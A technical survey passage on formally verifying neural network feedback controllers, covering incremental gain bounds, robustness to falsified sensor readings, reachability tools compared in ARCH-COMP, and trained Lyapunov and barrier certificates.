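Σ ‖e_k − e′_k‖² ≤ g² Σ ‖d_k − d′_k‖² + c

Both sums run from k = 0 to K, and c depends only on the two starting states and is zero if they are equal.

The direct way to bound g is one large semidefinite program with the slope restriction of every neuron. It can run out of memory on deep networks. The small-gain test needs only the network's Lipschitz constant, so it works at any depth, but its bounds are looser. The new method lies between the two. It splits the large condition into one inequality for the plant and one for the network, linked by matrices Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃. If Δv and Δu are the changes in the network's input and output, the network inequality guarantees

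ΔvᵀY₁Δv + 2ΔvᵀY₃Δu + ΔuᵀY₂Δu ≤ 0

Setting Y₁ = −I, Y₂ = I/L² and Y₃ = 0 gives the Lipschitz bound ‖Δu‖ ≤ L‖Δv‖, and the method reduces to the small-gain test. A nonzero Y₃ can encode whether the output changes in the same direction as the input or in the opposite direction.

The algorithm alternates between two updates. It first runs a fast Lipschitz method on all layers except the last, then adjusts Y₂ and Y₃ together with the plant's Lyapunov function. It then holds these results for the network fixed and improves Y₁. For a network with 5,000 layers of 50 neurons, the full program would have a row for each of the 250,000 neurons, while the reduced program has rows for only the last 100 neurons, plus a few for the plant.

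Wang, Seiler and colleagues compared the methods on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. For a plant with five state variables and networks with 50 neurons per layer, they obtained these upper bounds on the incremental gain:

| Method | 20 layers | 60 layers | 100 layers | 5,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full semidefinite program | 7.76 | 7.68 | out of memory | out of memory |
| New method, exact penalty | 7.91 | 7.75 | 7.98 | out of memory |
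| Small gain, exact penalty | 9.82 | 9.20 | 9.72 | out of memory |
| New method, row sums | 8.85 | 8.54 | 8.75 | 7.72 |
| Small gain, row sums | 10.74 | 10.73 | 11.40 | 10.29 |

"Exact penalty" and "row sums" refer to the Lipschitz method used inside each test. With 20 layers, the small-gain bound is 27 percent above the full program's bound, and the new method's bound is 2 percent above it. The paper reports that the new method takes about as long as the small-gain test. The times cover one check at the final value of g, not the search for it.

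In a spacecraft docking example, the upper bounds on the gain were 1.15 for the full program, 1.23 for the new method and 1.79 for small gain. The network has two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and the thrust can deviate by 5 percent from the command. A linear controller provides most of the control and the network only adds a bounded correction, so the example is easier than one in which the network has to stabilise the plant. The bounds can be used to rank the methods, but not to determine the true gain.

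The full program shares a weakness with LipSDP because it also omits the biases. When the small network is connected to the plant x⁺ = 0.9x + u, the slope of the loop lies between 0.1 and 0.9, so any two trajectories approach each other. But the program cannot prove this, because the slope restrictions alone allow the second neuron to be active without the first, which would give a slope of 1.7.

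A constraint on the whole network would work here, since Δu always lies between −0.8Δx and 0. *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* proposes a semidefinite program that certifies quadratic bounds of this general kind over a chosen region, including one-sided Lipschitz bounds, which retain the sign. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) uses local incremental constraints to design controllers, and acknowledges that these constraints make the result more conservative.

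### False sensor readings

A faulty sensor or an attacker can change the state that the controller sees. Suppose the network receives x + s instead of x, where |s| ≤ δ and s can change at every step:

x⁺ = 1.2x + π(x + s)

The controller's Lipschitz bound is 0.8, so a reading error of size δ changes the control input u by at most 0.8δ. This change acts on the plant like a disturbance of the same size. The loop tolerates disturbances up to 0.75, so it is guaranteed to tolerate reading errors up to 0.75/0.8 = 0.9375.

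The exact limit follows from the pieces of the network. On |x| ≤ m, the worst case is a state at m that the sensor reports as m − δ. The interval is invariant if the controller still pushes back by at least 0.2m:

0.8(m − δ) ≥ 0.2m if m − δ ≤ 1.25, which gives m ≥ 4δ/3

1 ≥ 0.2m if m − δ ≥ 1.25, which gives m ≤ 5

Some m meets these conditions as long as δ ≤ 3.75, four times the Lipschitz result. The invariant intervals compare as follows:

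| Reading error δ | Values of m from the Lipschitz bound | Exact values of m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 to 3 | 0.67 to 5 |
| 0.9375 | 1.25 only | 1.25 to 5 |
| 2 | none | 2.67 to 5 |
| 3.75 | none | 5 only |

For small states the Lipschitz argument is exact, because the network has slope −0.8 there. For large states it overestimates the effect of the error. At x = 4 with an error of 0.5, the controller reads at least 3.5 and still outputs −1, so the error has no effect, but under the Lipschitz bound it counts as a disturbance of 0.4. If an outside disturbance of size d acts as well, the limits fall to 0.9375 − 1.25d and 3.75 − 5d, and their ratio is still four. In larger loops, a verifier can get the tighter result by treating s as an additional input and bounding the next state over x and s together.

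An early study of this problem found a gap of similar size. Wang, Weng and Daniel trained a ReLU network with 16 neurons per hidden layer to balance a pole on a cart, and let an adversary falsify the measured angle at every step. Their certificate combines an output bound for the network with a bound on the plant's response:

1. Assume that the measurements stay within some range, and use a verifier such as CROWN to bound the network's output on it, after moving a linear part of the controller into the plant.
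2. Compute how far the measurements can move under that output and the worst false readings.
3. If they stay within the assumed range, the range is invariant. Otherwise, enlarge it and repeat.

Because the method needs only a bound on the output, it also works for controllers that jump between discrete actions and have no finite Lipschitz constant. With the pole's angle limited to about 0.7 degrees, it certified reading errors of about 0.074 degrees, 5.3 times the 0.014 degrees from a small-gain test. The small-gain figure is not a valid certificate and may be too high, because the test used a sampled estimate of the local Lipschitz constant, which can be too low. Since the experiment used a linearised model of the cart and pole and predates the quadratic-constraint methods above, the factor of 5.3 is weak evidence of how Lipschitz methods would compare today.

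The study also shows that random tests can underestimate the effect of persistent errors. With random reading errors of up to 0.07 degrees, the pole never moved more than 0.073 degrees in a million steps. A sequence of errors of the same size, timed to excite the loop's resonance, moved it 0.44 degrees.

Later methods addressed different parts of this problem. Song, Wang and Yang also use an output verifier to prove invariance, but they include no disturbance. Wang, Seiler and colleagues do include disturbances, but their incremental gain limits a sum of squares over time. Wang, Weng and Daniel had already objected in 2019 that such bounds do not suit an attacker who never stops. For such an attacker, a gain of 1.23 limits the root-mean-square deviation over a long run to 1.23 times the root-mean-square disturbance, but it does not directly keep the largest deviation within a safety limit.

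## Reachable sets over a finite time

Reachable sets bound the state separately at each time step, as a safety limit requires. The forward reachable set Rₖ contains every state that the loop can occupy k steps after starting in the initial set I:

R₀ = I, Rₖ₊₁ = {g(x, w) : x ∈ Rₖ, w ∈ W}

The backward reachable set Pₖ contains every state from which some disturbance can bring the loop into a target set A in k steps:

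P₀ = A, Pₖ₊₁ = {x : g(x, w) ∈ Pₖ for some w ∈ W}

The loop cannot be in A at step k exactly when Rₖ and A are disjoint, or equivalently when I and Pₖ are disjoint. The exact sets are usually too complicated to compute, so most tools compute larger sets, called over-approximations. If the larger set is disjoint from A, the proof is sound; otherwise the answer is "unknown".

The small loop's update rule is increasing, so the two ends of the interval determine each forward set. From a start between 0 and 2, the exact sets are these:

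| Step | No disturbance | d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1.4 | −0.1 to 1.5 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.68 | −0.14 to 0.9 |
| 3 | 0 to 0.272 | −0.156 to 0.46 |
| 5 | 0 to 0.044 | −0.165 to 0.214 |

### Finite time and unlimited time

A finite-time guarantee can hold where no invariant set exists. With d = 0.8, the small loop has no bounded RPI set, but a state that starts at 0 stays below 2 in absolute value for ten steps and can first exceed 2 on the eleventh. Ten steps may be enough for a manoeuvre that ends, such as parking. Unlike an RPI set, reachable sets are also indexed by time, so they can prove that a vehicle arrives before a deadline or crosses a junction before another vehicle reaches it.

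Checking one step is enough to show that a set is RPI, and the result holds for all later times. If a reachability proof shows that the system is safe for k steps, and Rₖ lies inside a known RPI set that avoids the unsafe states, the system is safe for all time.

### How the error grows

For the undisturbed loop with x from 0 to 2, adding the controller's range to the plant's gives −1 to 2.4, while linear bounds on the composed loop give the true range of 0 to 1.4. Everett notes that some closed-loop methods assume the controller could output its extreme values at every state.

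The difference becomes much larger when each result is the starting interval for the next step:

| Step | Adding the two ranges | Linear bounds on the composed loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 to 2.4 | 0 to 1.4 |
| 2 | −2.2 to 3.68 | 0 to 0.68 |
| 3 | −3.64 to 5.42 | 0 to 0.272 |
| 5 | −7.44 to 10.0 | 0 to 0.044 |

From the third step on, the interval in the middle column covers all three regions of the network, so the computed range of u is −1 to 1. Each further step multiplies the interval's width by 1.2 and adds 2, so the computed set grows without limit even though the loop converges.

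With several state variables, the shape of the set causes another error, known as the wrapping effect. In the loop that rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 10 percent, each new box is 1.27 times as wide as the last. If the initial set is the square |a| ≤ 1, |b| ≤ 1, the box extends to 11.2 in each direction after ten steps, while the true set is a square that extends to 0.35. This loop is linear and contains no network, so all the error comes from the boxes.

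### Splitting the initial set

Splitting reduces the error within a step. If we cut the interval from 0 to 2 into four equal pieces and add the two ranges on each piece, the sums together cover −0.4 to 1.4 instead of −1 to 2.4. With forty pieces, they cover −0.04 to 1.4. This takes little computation with one state variable, but dividing each variable's range into ten makes 10,000 pieces with four variables and a million with six.

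Splitting is therefore useful only where it can improve the result. Everett describes a rule that uses simulation to decide where to split. It evaluates the network at random inputs and draws a box around the outputs, which the final answer must contain. If the computed bounds for a piece lie inside that box, splitting the piece cannot tighten the answer, so the procedure does not split it further.

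### Bounding several steps at once

*Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz et al., 2022) distinguishes concrete methods from symbolic ones. A concrete method computes a box for one step, then uses only that box as the starting point for the next. A symbolic method keeps the equations for several steps and bounds only the final state. For the rotating loop, ten steps rotate the starting square by 450 degrees and shrink it to 35 percent, so a symbolic method returns the exact square.

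Multi-step bounds can prove invariance where one-step boxes fail. Two steps of the rotating loop turn the square by 90 degrees and shrink it to 81 percent, so R₂ lies inside R₀. The union of R₀ and R₁ is therefore invariant, because each step maps R₀ onto R₁ and R₁ into R₀. In general, if Rₖ lies inside R₀, the union of R₀ to Rₖ₋₁ is RPI.

The symbolic form gives a larger problem, because bounding T steps at once involves T copies of the plant and the network. Rober and colleagues use this form throughout for linear plants, where each bound takes only a linear program. For nonlinear plants, they compute a few concrete sets, then one symbolic set across those steps, and repeat.

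### Ways to store a set

A tool's choice of set representation determines how much of this dependence survives from one step to the next. A zonotope, for example, consists of a centre plus a sum of vectors, called generators, whose coefficients range from −1 to 1. The interval from 0 to 2 becomes x = 1 + ξ₁ with |ξ₁| ≤ 1. The second neuron of the small network is undecided there, so a zonotope method encloses it between two parallel lines and adds a coefficient ξ₂ for the gap between them. The next state is then

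x⁺ = 0.5125 + 0.7ξ₁ + 0.1875ξ₂

This expression ranges from −0.375 to 1.4, so the lower end is looser than with the best linear bounds. But ξ₁ still refers to the initial state, and later steps can use that information.

A hybrid zonotope also allows binary coefficients, which must be exactly −1 or 1. Each undecided neuron gets one to record whether it is active, which makes the set exact for a ReLU network with a piecewise-affine plant. For initial states between 0 and 2, the undisturbed small loop needs two binary coefficients for any number of steps, because no neuron is undecided after the second step. In larger loops the number of binary coefficients can keep growing, and checking any property of the set, such as whether it touches an obstacle, requires solving a mixed-integer program.

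Taylor models are used for nonlinear plants in continuous time. They represent the state as a polynomial in the initial state and time, plus an interval that contains the error. A related approach replaces the network with a polynomial and an error bound. Reach-SDP (2020) instead describes the neurons by quadratic constraints, as LipSDP does, and uses semidefinite programming to find an ellipsoid or polytope that contains the possible next states.

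| Method | Stored set | Plants | What drives the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear bounds | box or polytope | linear, or any plant whose operations have linear bounds | number of pieces after splitting |
| Reach-SDP | ellipsoid or polytope | linear | size of the semidefinite program, which grows with the number of neurons |
| Taylor models | polynomial plus error interval | nonlinear, continuous time | number of polynomial terms |
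| Zonotopes | centre and generators | linear; nonlinear with an added error term | generators that accumulate over the steps |
| Hybrid zonotopes | zonotope with binary coefficients | piecewise affine | binary coefficients that accumulate over the steps |

For 12 state variables, a full polynomial of degree three has 455 terms per variable. Polynomial zonotopes lie between zonotopes and Taylor models. They allow products of coefficients and can represent curved, non-convex sets.

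### Working backwards through a network

Backward sets are useful when trajectories separate. Suppose a robot passes an obstacle on the left or right, depending on where it starts. A single convex forward set has to cover both routes, and therefore the obstacle between them. A backward set starts from the obstacle and may not intersect the initial set.

Running the calculation in reverse is difficult for a network, however, because ReLU(z) = 0 for every z ≤ 0, so infinitely many inputs can produce the same output. The small network, for example, outputs −1 for every x above 1.25, so knowing that u = −1 puts no upper limit on x. The weight matrices may not be invertible either. Bak and Tran avoided the problem for ACAS Xu by rounding states to a grid, which changes the system. Vincent and Schwager's method is exact but has to search through the network's regions.

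Rober and colleagues never run the network backwards. Suppose we want to know which states of the undisturbed small loop lead to a next state between 1 and 1.4. Their method for linear plants takes three steps:

1. Ignore the network and allow any input within the limits. With u between −1 and 1, only states from 0 to 2 can reach the target.
2. Bound the network over these states with CROWN, an ordinary forward calculation. On this interval, −0.8x ≤ u ≤ −0.5x.
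3. Find all states for which some input between the two bounds leads to the target. This requires 0.4x ≤ 1.4 and 0.7x ≥ 1, which leaves the states from 1.43 to 2.

The exact range is 1.67 to 2, so the result is sound but somewhat too wide. Cutting the interval at x = 1 before the second step eliminates the left half and gives a tighter range of 1.6 to 2.

For a goal set, it is instead safe to leave out states that reach the target but not to include states that miss it, so the third step must keep only states for which every input between the bounds leads to the target. In this example no state meets that condition, although all states from 1.67 to 2 reach the target.

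With n state variables, r pieces and T time steps, the method solves up to 2nrT linear programs, or 12,000 for six variables, 100 pieces and ten steps. It skips programs that cannot enlarge the result. For nonlinear plants, Rober and colleagues enclose the dynamics between piecewise-linear bounds and encode the ReLU network exactly, which turns the linear programs into mixed-integer ones. They report a safety proof for a system with six state variables.

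Backward methods are at a disadvantage on stable loops. Near the origin, each forward step of the small loop multiplies distances by 0.4, so each backward step multiplies distances, and any error in the set, by 2.5. Rober and colleagues therefore restrict the search to states that the plant can realistically occupy.

### Closed-loop tools in competition

ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition for tools that verify continuous and hybrid systems, and it has had a category for neural network controllers since 2019. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the results of four tools on 12 benchmarks, all run on the same server. In most benchmarks, the plant moves in continuous time, while the network reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its output until the next reading, so the tools must also account for the plant's motion between readings.

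CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the plant, and JuliaReach combines zonotopes with Taylor models. Where these three tools proved a property, the table gives the time in seconds:

| Benchmark | State variables | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
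| Cart with rotating weight, ReLU controller | 4 | 20 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 66 |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 50 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 20 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | 20 | not solved | 67 | 825 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 | 3,466 | not solved |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 30 | 412 | 135 | not solved |
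| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 30 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | not solved | not solved | not solved |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 500 | not solved | not solved | not solved |

All three tools also found violations in the 12-variable airplane benchmark and in the double pendulum benchmark with the "more robust" controller, each in under seven seconds. That controller must meet tighter limits than the "less robust" one, so these results can't be used to rank the two.

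In the aircraft collision benchmark, the pilot can respond to an advisory with any of several accelerations. CORA and CROWN-Reach decided each of the eight cases in under half a second, but they fixed the pilot's choice in advance, either to the middle acceleration or to the one that brings the aircraft closer together. Their proofs therefore do not cover every sequence of responses the original specification allows.

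The number of state variables alone does not predict the difficulty. In the quadrotor benchmark, six of the 12 state variables can each start anywhere in a range 0.8 wide. CORA took at most 33 seconds on it, while CROWN-Reach split the initial set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only when the range was 100 times narrower in each variable. The attitude benchmark was much easier, and its initial set is only 0.01 wide in each variable.

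Both unsolved benchmarks have four state variables. For the pole on a cart, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a proof covering ten seconds has to pass the set of possible states through the network 500 times. CORA completed the proof after shrinking each initial range to 40 percent of its width, which leaves under 3 percent of the original volume. For the docking problem, Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear safety condition, a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft gets closer. The margin is also tiny, since the speed at one corner of the initial set is already 98 percent of the limit. JuliaReach could prove safety after halving the range of initial velocities.

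How a controller is trained can matter more than which tool verifies it. The two navigation controllers are the same size, but the robust one was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified it about 180 times faster than the standard one.

The fourth tool, immrax, uses intervals and polytopes and was often the fastest, taking 0.12 seconds for cruise control. However, it assumes that the network updates its output continuously, so it analyzes a different control loop from the other three tools. Under that assumption, the single pendulum violates its specification, although the other tools proved it safe with periodic updates. For attitude control, the report's table lists immrax's result as a violation, but its text describes a successful proof.

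*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) presented results for these four tools and NNV on the same benchmarks and server a year earlier. The four tools solved essentially the same instances in both years. JuliaReach cut its time for the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14 after its developers rewrote its Taylor-model software. NNV proved the single pendulum safe in 99 seconds after splitting the initial set into 1,400 pieces.

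These controllers have at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, so they are far smaller than the largest networks in the open-loop competition. The developers also tuned their tools to each benchmark, and the reported times exclude that tuning. An engineer with a new loop of similar size will probably need to spend time choosing splits and tolerances before a proof succeeds.

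## Neural Lyapunov and barrier functions for nonlinear systems

The equations of a pendulum contain the sine of its angle, so no finite list of affine rules describes it exactly. This rules out methods that search for a Lyapunov function region by region. Reachability tools can handle such systems, but their proofs usually cover a fixed number of steps. To get a guarantee without a time limit, researchers train a second network as a Lyapunov or barrier function, then use a verifier to check it for every state in a box. As with the trained change of coordinates by Song and colleagues, flaws in the training cannot make the proof unsound.

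### The conditions in discrete time

Let g be the closed loop without disturbance, with its equilibrium at 0, and let B be a box around it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, require V(0) = 0, V(x) > 0 elsewhere, and

for every x in B with V(x) < ρ: V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) ∈ B

At each step, V must fall by at least a constant fraction κ, between 0 and 1. The sublevel set S consists of the states in B with V(x) < ρ. The condition keeps the state in S and shrinks V geometrically to zero, so S lies within the region of attraction.

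The function V = |x|, which proved convergence for the undisturbed small loop, is a two-neuron network, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). It meets the condition with κ = 0.05 for ρ = 4, but for ρ = 4.9, κ must be as small as 0.004.

A barrier function h proves safety without convergence. It must satisfy three conditions:

- h(x) ≥ 0 for every initial state
- h(x) < 0 for every unsafe state
- if h(x) ≥ 0, then h(g(x, w)) ≥ 0 for every w in W

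The set where h(x) ≥ 0 is then robustly positively invariant (RPI). For the small loop with d = 0.1, h(x) = 4.5 − |x| meets the third condition and describes the maximal RPI set.

### From a verified box to a certified region

Shi and colleagues keep the state in the box by including g(x) ∈ B in the condition. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, handle this in a separate step. They first prove that V decreases on a box X. They then choose a larger box that contains every next state from X and compute the minimum c* of V over the part of the larger box outside X.

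For any c below c*, the states in X with V(x) < c form an invariant set. From any state in this set, the next state lies in the larger box and has V below c*, so it must be in X. The set must be restricted to X because a non-convex V might fall below c again farther away.

The shape of V determines how much of the box this step certifies. For example, V = 2ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) also decreases everywhere in the box |x| < 4 except at zero. But V is 4 at x = −4 and 8 at x = 4, so c* = 4 and the certified region is −4 < x < 2. The states from 2 to 4 also converge, but this V cannot certify them.

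### Close to the equilibrium

V cannot decrease at the equilibrium, and near it the decrease can be smaller than the error in the verifier's bounds. For example, on the interval from 0 to q in the middle region of the small loop, plain interval arithmetic puts V(g(x)) between 0 and 0.4q and V(x) between 0 and q, so its upper bound on the change in V is 0.4q. Halving the interval halves this bound but never makes it zero. Linear bounds are exact here, but they would have a small error if the plant contained a sine.

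One remedy is to allow a tolerance, as in an example by Li and colleagues where the verifier checks that V(g(x)) − 0.9V(x) is less than 10⁻⁶. If the state stays in the verified region, this proves that V eventually falls to about 10⁻⁵, but not that it reaches zero.

Another remedy is to exclude a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium from verification. Ledesma Martin and Pauli note that, under further conditions, this can prove practical stability (the state ends up close to the equilibrium) but not asymptotic stability. The verifier has not checked where the state goes from inside the excluded set. In discrete time it could jump a long way, so a separate argument must show that it cannot leave the certified region. For a nonlinear plant, the eigenvalue test that Chen and colleagues used near the origin also needs a bound on the linearisation error.

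A persistent disturbance can also raise V near the origin. In the small loop with d = 0.1, V = |x| is guaranteed to decrease only when |x| > 1/6. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) therefore require V to decrease only at distances of at least μ from the origin, and prove ultimate boundedness. They also check that the ball of radius μ fits inside the certified region.

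### Training on counterexamples

The alternation between learner and verifier that Chen and colleagues used is known as counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). With a neural V, gradient descent replaces their convex learning problem, so there is no longer a bound on the number of rounds. The learner usually trains the controller at the same time. The version by Ledesma Martin and Pauli has three phases:

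1. Train the controller to imitate a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), the optimal linear controller for the linearised plant. Joint training from random weights often fails.
2. Train V for this controller. The loss penalises sampled states where V does not fall by a set margin. Every ten epochs, a gradient search looks for states where V rises and adds them to the training data.
3. Train both networks together and pass them to the verifier. If the proof fails, add the states it returns and repeat this phase.

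The verifier divides the box of states into cells. On each cell, α,β-CROWN bounds the nonlinear plant between two affine functions, and the verifier encodes the networks exactly with binary variables. A solver then maximises the change in the Lyapunov function V over the cell. A negative maximum proves that V decreases throughout the cell. A positive maximum may come from the gap between the two affine functions, so the state the solver returns is not always a real counterexample.

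The verifier has less to check if V is positive by construction. Ledesma Martin and Pauli compare several such designs:

| Design | V(x) | Solver |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU network | ReLU(r(x) − r(0)) + ε‖x‖₁ | MILP |
| Input-convex network | the same with a convex r, or with ε‖x‖² as the last term | MILP, or quadratic for ‖x‖² |
| PLNet | ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖² | quadratic |

In the first two designs, r is the underlying network. In a PLNet (Polyak-Łojasiewicz network), G changes the distance between any two points by a factor between μ and ν, two constants the designer chooses. V therefore lies between μ²‖x‖²/2 and ν²‖x‖²/2. If the verified box extends a distance d from the origin in every direction, the certified region contains at least a ball of radius μd/ν.

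For a pendulum with r = 12 and μ = 0.5, this guarantees an area of 113 when ν = 1 and only 0.4 when ν = 16. The certified areas were far larger, at 262 and 64 respectively, but they confirm that keeping ν close to μ helps.

Over five training runs on the pendulum, PLNets had an average certified area of 132 and needed one round each. The other neural designs averaged between 25 and 50 and usually needed several rounds. A quadratic function xᵀPx had a certified area of 60, larger than the average for every neural design except the PLNet. The quadratic function also beat every neural design except the PLNet on a path-tracking vehicle before the verifier enlarged the box.

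### Training on bounds

A search for counterexamples does not show how hard the final proof will be. For V = |x| and x between 1.25 and 2, each step of the undisturbed small loop reduces V by at least 0.6, so counterexample training would find nothing to correct. But plain interval bounds give V(g(x)) ≤ 1.4 and V(x) ≥ 1.25, so the upper bound on the change in V is +0.15 and the proof fails. Splitting the interval at 1.625 gives upper bounds of −0.3 and −0.225, which proves the decrease on both halves.

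Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound (CT-BaB), the method of Shi and colleagues, minimises such bounds during training. It combines the whole condition into one number that is positive only where the condition fails:

min{ρ − V(x), max(0, V(g(x)) − (1 − κ)V(x)) + distance by which g(x) leaves B}

The first entry is zero or negative outside the sublevel set, where no condition applies. The training data are boxes that together cover B. For each box, the main part of the loss is an upper bound on this number. The bound is differentiable, so gradient descent can adjust both networks to reduce it. A second part of the loss penalises violations that a gradient search finds at single states.

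After each epoch, the method halves every box it could not verify, along the dimension that reduces the loss most. The loss also penalises having too few random states inside the sublevel set, because training could otherwise satisfy the condition by shrinking the set to almost nothing. After training, α,β-CROWN completes the proof, starting from the boxes created during training.

Shi and colleagues compare CT-BaB with *Lyapunov-stable neural control for state and output feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024), the best earlier method based on counterexamples. The table gives verification times and the share of the box that each method certified, calculated from the reported volumes:

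| Plant | States | Earlier method: time | Share | CT-BaB: time | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, large torque | 2 | 33 s | 42% | 1.8 s | 88% |
| Path tracking, small torque | 2 | 34 s | 29% | 3.6 s | 39% |
| Pendulum, output feedback | 4 | 94 s | 27% | 5.3 s | 52% |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | no result | | 2.7 s | 8% |
| Take-off and landing drone | 6 | no result | | 16 s | 0.9% |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 h | 0.06% | 49 s | 1.0% |
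| Planar quadrotor, output feedback | 8 | 8.9 h | 0.0007% | 0.8 h | 0.1% |

With output feedback, the controller receives only some measurements and has to estimate the state, so the proof needs extra variables for the estimation error. For the last quadrotor, CT-BaB's region has 164 times the volume of the earlier region, which in eight dimensions corresponds to less than twice the width in each direction.

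The times exclude training, which took two hours for the last quadrotor. Verification of that system reused the boxes from training. When α,β-CROWN started from the undivided box instead, it had not finished after 12 hours. The two methods produce different controllers, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from a better V and how much from a controller that stabilises more states.

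### The choice of box

The two studies share two plants with the same input limits and the same initial boxes, so we can compare their certified areas. The figures for PLNets and quadratic functions are averages over five runs:

| Method | Pendulum | Path tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Whole initial box | 576 | 36 |
| Quadratic function | 60 | 12.1 |
| PLNet | 132 | 13.6 |
| Yang and colleagues | 239 | 18.3 |
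| CT-BaB | 505 | 20.8 |
| PLNet, enlarged box | 821 | 24.2 |
| Quadratic function, enlarged box | 324 | 55.8 |

For the last two rows, Ledesma Martin and Pauli kept the trained networks and verified successive rings around the initial box until a proof failed. This took between 20 seconds and two and a half minutes on average. On the path-tracking vehicle, the enlarged quadratic region is larger than the entire box CT-BaB used. CT-BaB had already certified 88 percent of its pendulum box, so it might also have benefited from a larger box. The certified area therefore depends partly on the box chosen before training, and a large neural region is weak evidence that a simpler function would have failed.

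### SMT solvers and bound propagation on the same plants

Many earlier studies of continuous-time plants checked the Lyapunov condition with a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which searches for a solution to a formula that combines logic and arithmetic. The formula describes a state that violates the condition, so the condition holds if the solver proves that no solution exists. dReal, a widely used SMT solver, accepts formulas with sines and exponentials.

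Wei and colleagues timed dReal, α,β-CROWN and their own verifier on six continuous-time plants with disturbances. The rate of change of V is ∇V·ẋ, and the proof has to cover the worst disturbance at each state. These are the times for the decrease condition when V has two layers:

| Plant | States | dReal | α,β-CROWN | Wei and colleagues' verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | about 989 s; 2 of 4 runs timed out | 4.4 s | 0.7 s |
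| Unicycle | 2 | 3.8 s | numerical failure | 1.9 s |
| Third-order system | 3 | about 107 s; 3 of 4 runs timed out | numerical failure | 1.3 s |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | over 4 h | numerical failure | 13 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | over 6 h | numerical failure | 8.4 min |
| Robot arm | 8 | over 12 h | internal error | 9.5 h |

dReal runs only on the central processor, while the other two columns used a graphics processor. The new verifier was also far faster than dReal on the central processor in most cases, so the hardware explains only part of the difference. α,β-CROWN did prove that V is positive for all six plants, in at most 14 seconds each. Its failures on the decrease condition were errors in the calculation and do not show that its bounds are too loose. Its developers might have avoided them, and in the discrete-time experiments by Shi and colleagues it completed proofs with six and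 eight states.

Wei and colleagues' verifier gets its speed from the design of V. They build V from layers with a prescribed Lipschitz constant, which also gives cheap bounds on its second and third derivatives. Suppose the verifier must show Φ ≥ 0 on a box with midpoint m and half-widths v. With a Lipschitz constant K for Φ, or a bound H on its second derivatives, it can use

Φ(x) ≥ Φ(m) − K‖v‖

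Φ(x) ≥ Φ(m) − |∇Φ(m)|·v − ½H‖v‖²

The error in the second bound shrinks with the square of the box size. If Φ(m) = 0.01, the gradient at m is zero, and K = H = 1, the first bound works for boxes with ‖v‖ up to 0.01 and the second for boxes with ‖v‖ up to 0.14. A third bound uses third derivatives in the same way. Input limits make the decrease condition nonsmooth, so it needs a modified version of these bounds.

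The verifier can also stop and report success once its upper and lower estimates of the minimum of Φ are within δ of each other, which proves only that Φ ≥ −δ. V is still guaranteed to decrease everywhere outside the excluded ball if the condition being checked requires it to fall faster than δ there.

The choice of δ also affects comparisons of speed. Halving the Lipschitz constant of V reduced the time for the robot arm from 9.5 to 5.1 hours. But scaling V by a positive constant does not change what it proves, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller Lipschitz constant with the same δ lowers the relative precision.

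The proofs covered useful regions on the smaller plants. For the pendulum, the invariant region filled 72 percent of the state box, compared with 23 percent for LQR and 29 percent for Neural Lyapunov Control, a method from 2019. For the unicycle, it filled 62 percent, compared with 51 percent for LQR and 44 percent for Neural Lyapunov Control.

Two benchmarks in the 2026 verification competition test proofs about control certificates. In LSNC-ReLU, a ReLU network replaces the quadrotor's dynamics so that ordinary network verifiers can handle them. Any result applies to that learned model. The other, cersyve, has nine tasks with two to six state variables.

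### An exact test for ReLU barrier functions

For a continuous-time plant ẋ = f(x), the safe set h(x) ≥ 0 is invariant if the flow never points outwards at its boundary. When h is a ReLU network, it has kinks where its gradient does not exist, and the boundary usually crosses them. Some earlier methods assigned the ReLU a slope of 0 or 1 at the kink, which is not rigorous.

Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, prove a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. Let h(x) = wᵢ·x + bᵢ on region i. The safe set is invariant exactly when

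wᵢ·f(x) ≥ 0 for every border point x in region i

for every region that contains a full piece of the border, such as a line segment in two dimensions. Regions that touch the border only at a corner need no check. The theorem assumes that h is zero only on the border, which excludes flat areas where h = 0.

For example, h = 1 − |a| − |b| describes a diamond with four border pieces. On the piece with a, b ≥ 0, w = (−1, −1). Under the flow ẋ = −x, w·f = a + b = 1 on this piece, so the condition holds there and, by symmetry, on the other three pieces. Under the rotation ȧ = −b, ḃ = a, w·f = b − a, which is −1 at the corner (1, 0), so the test fails because the flow leaves the diamond there.

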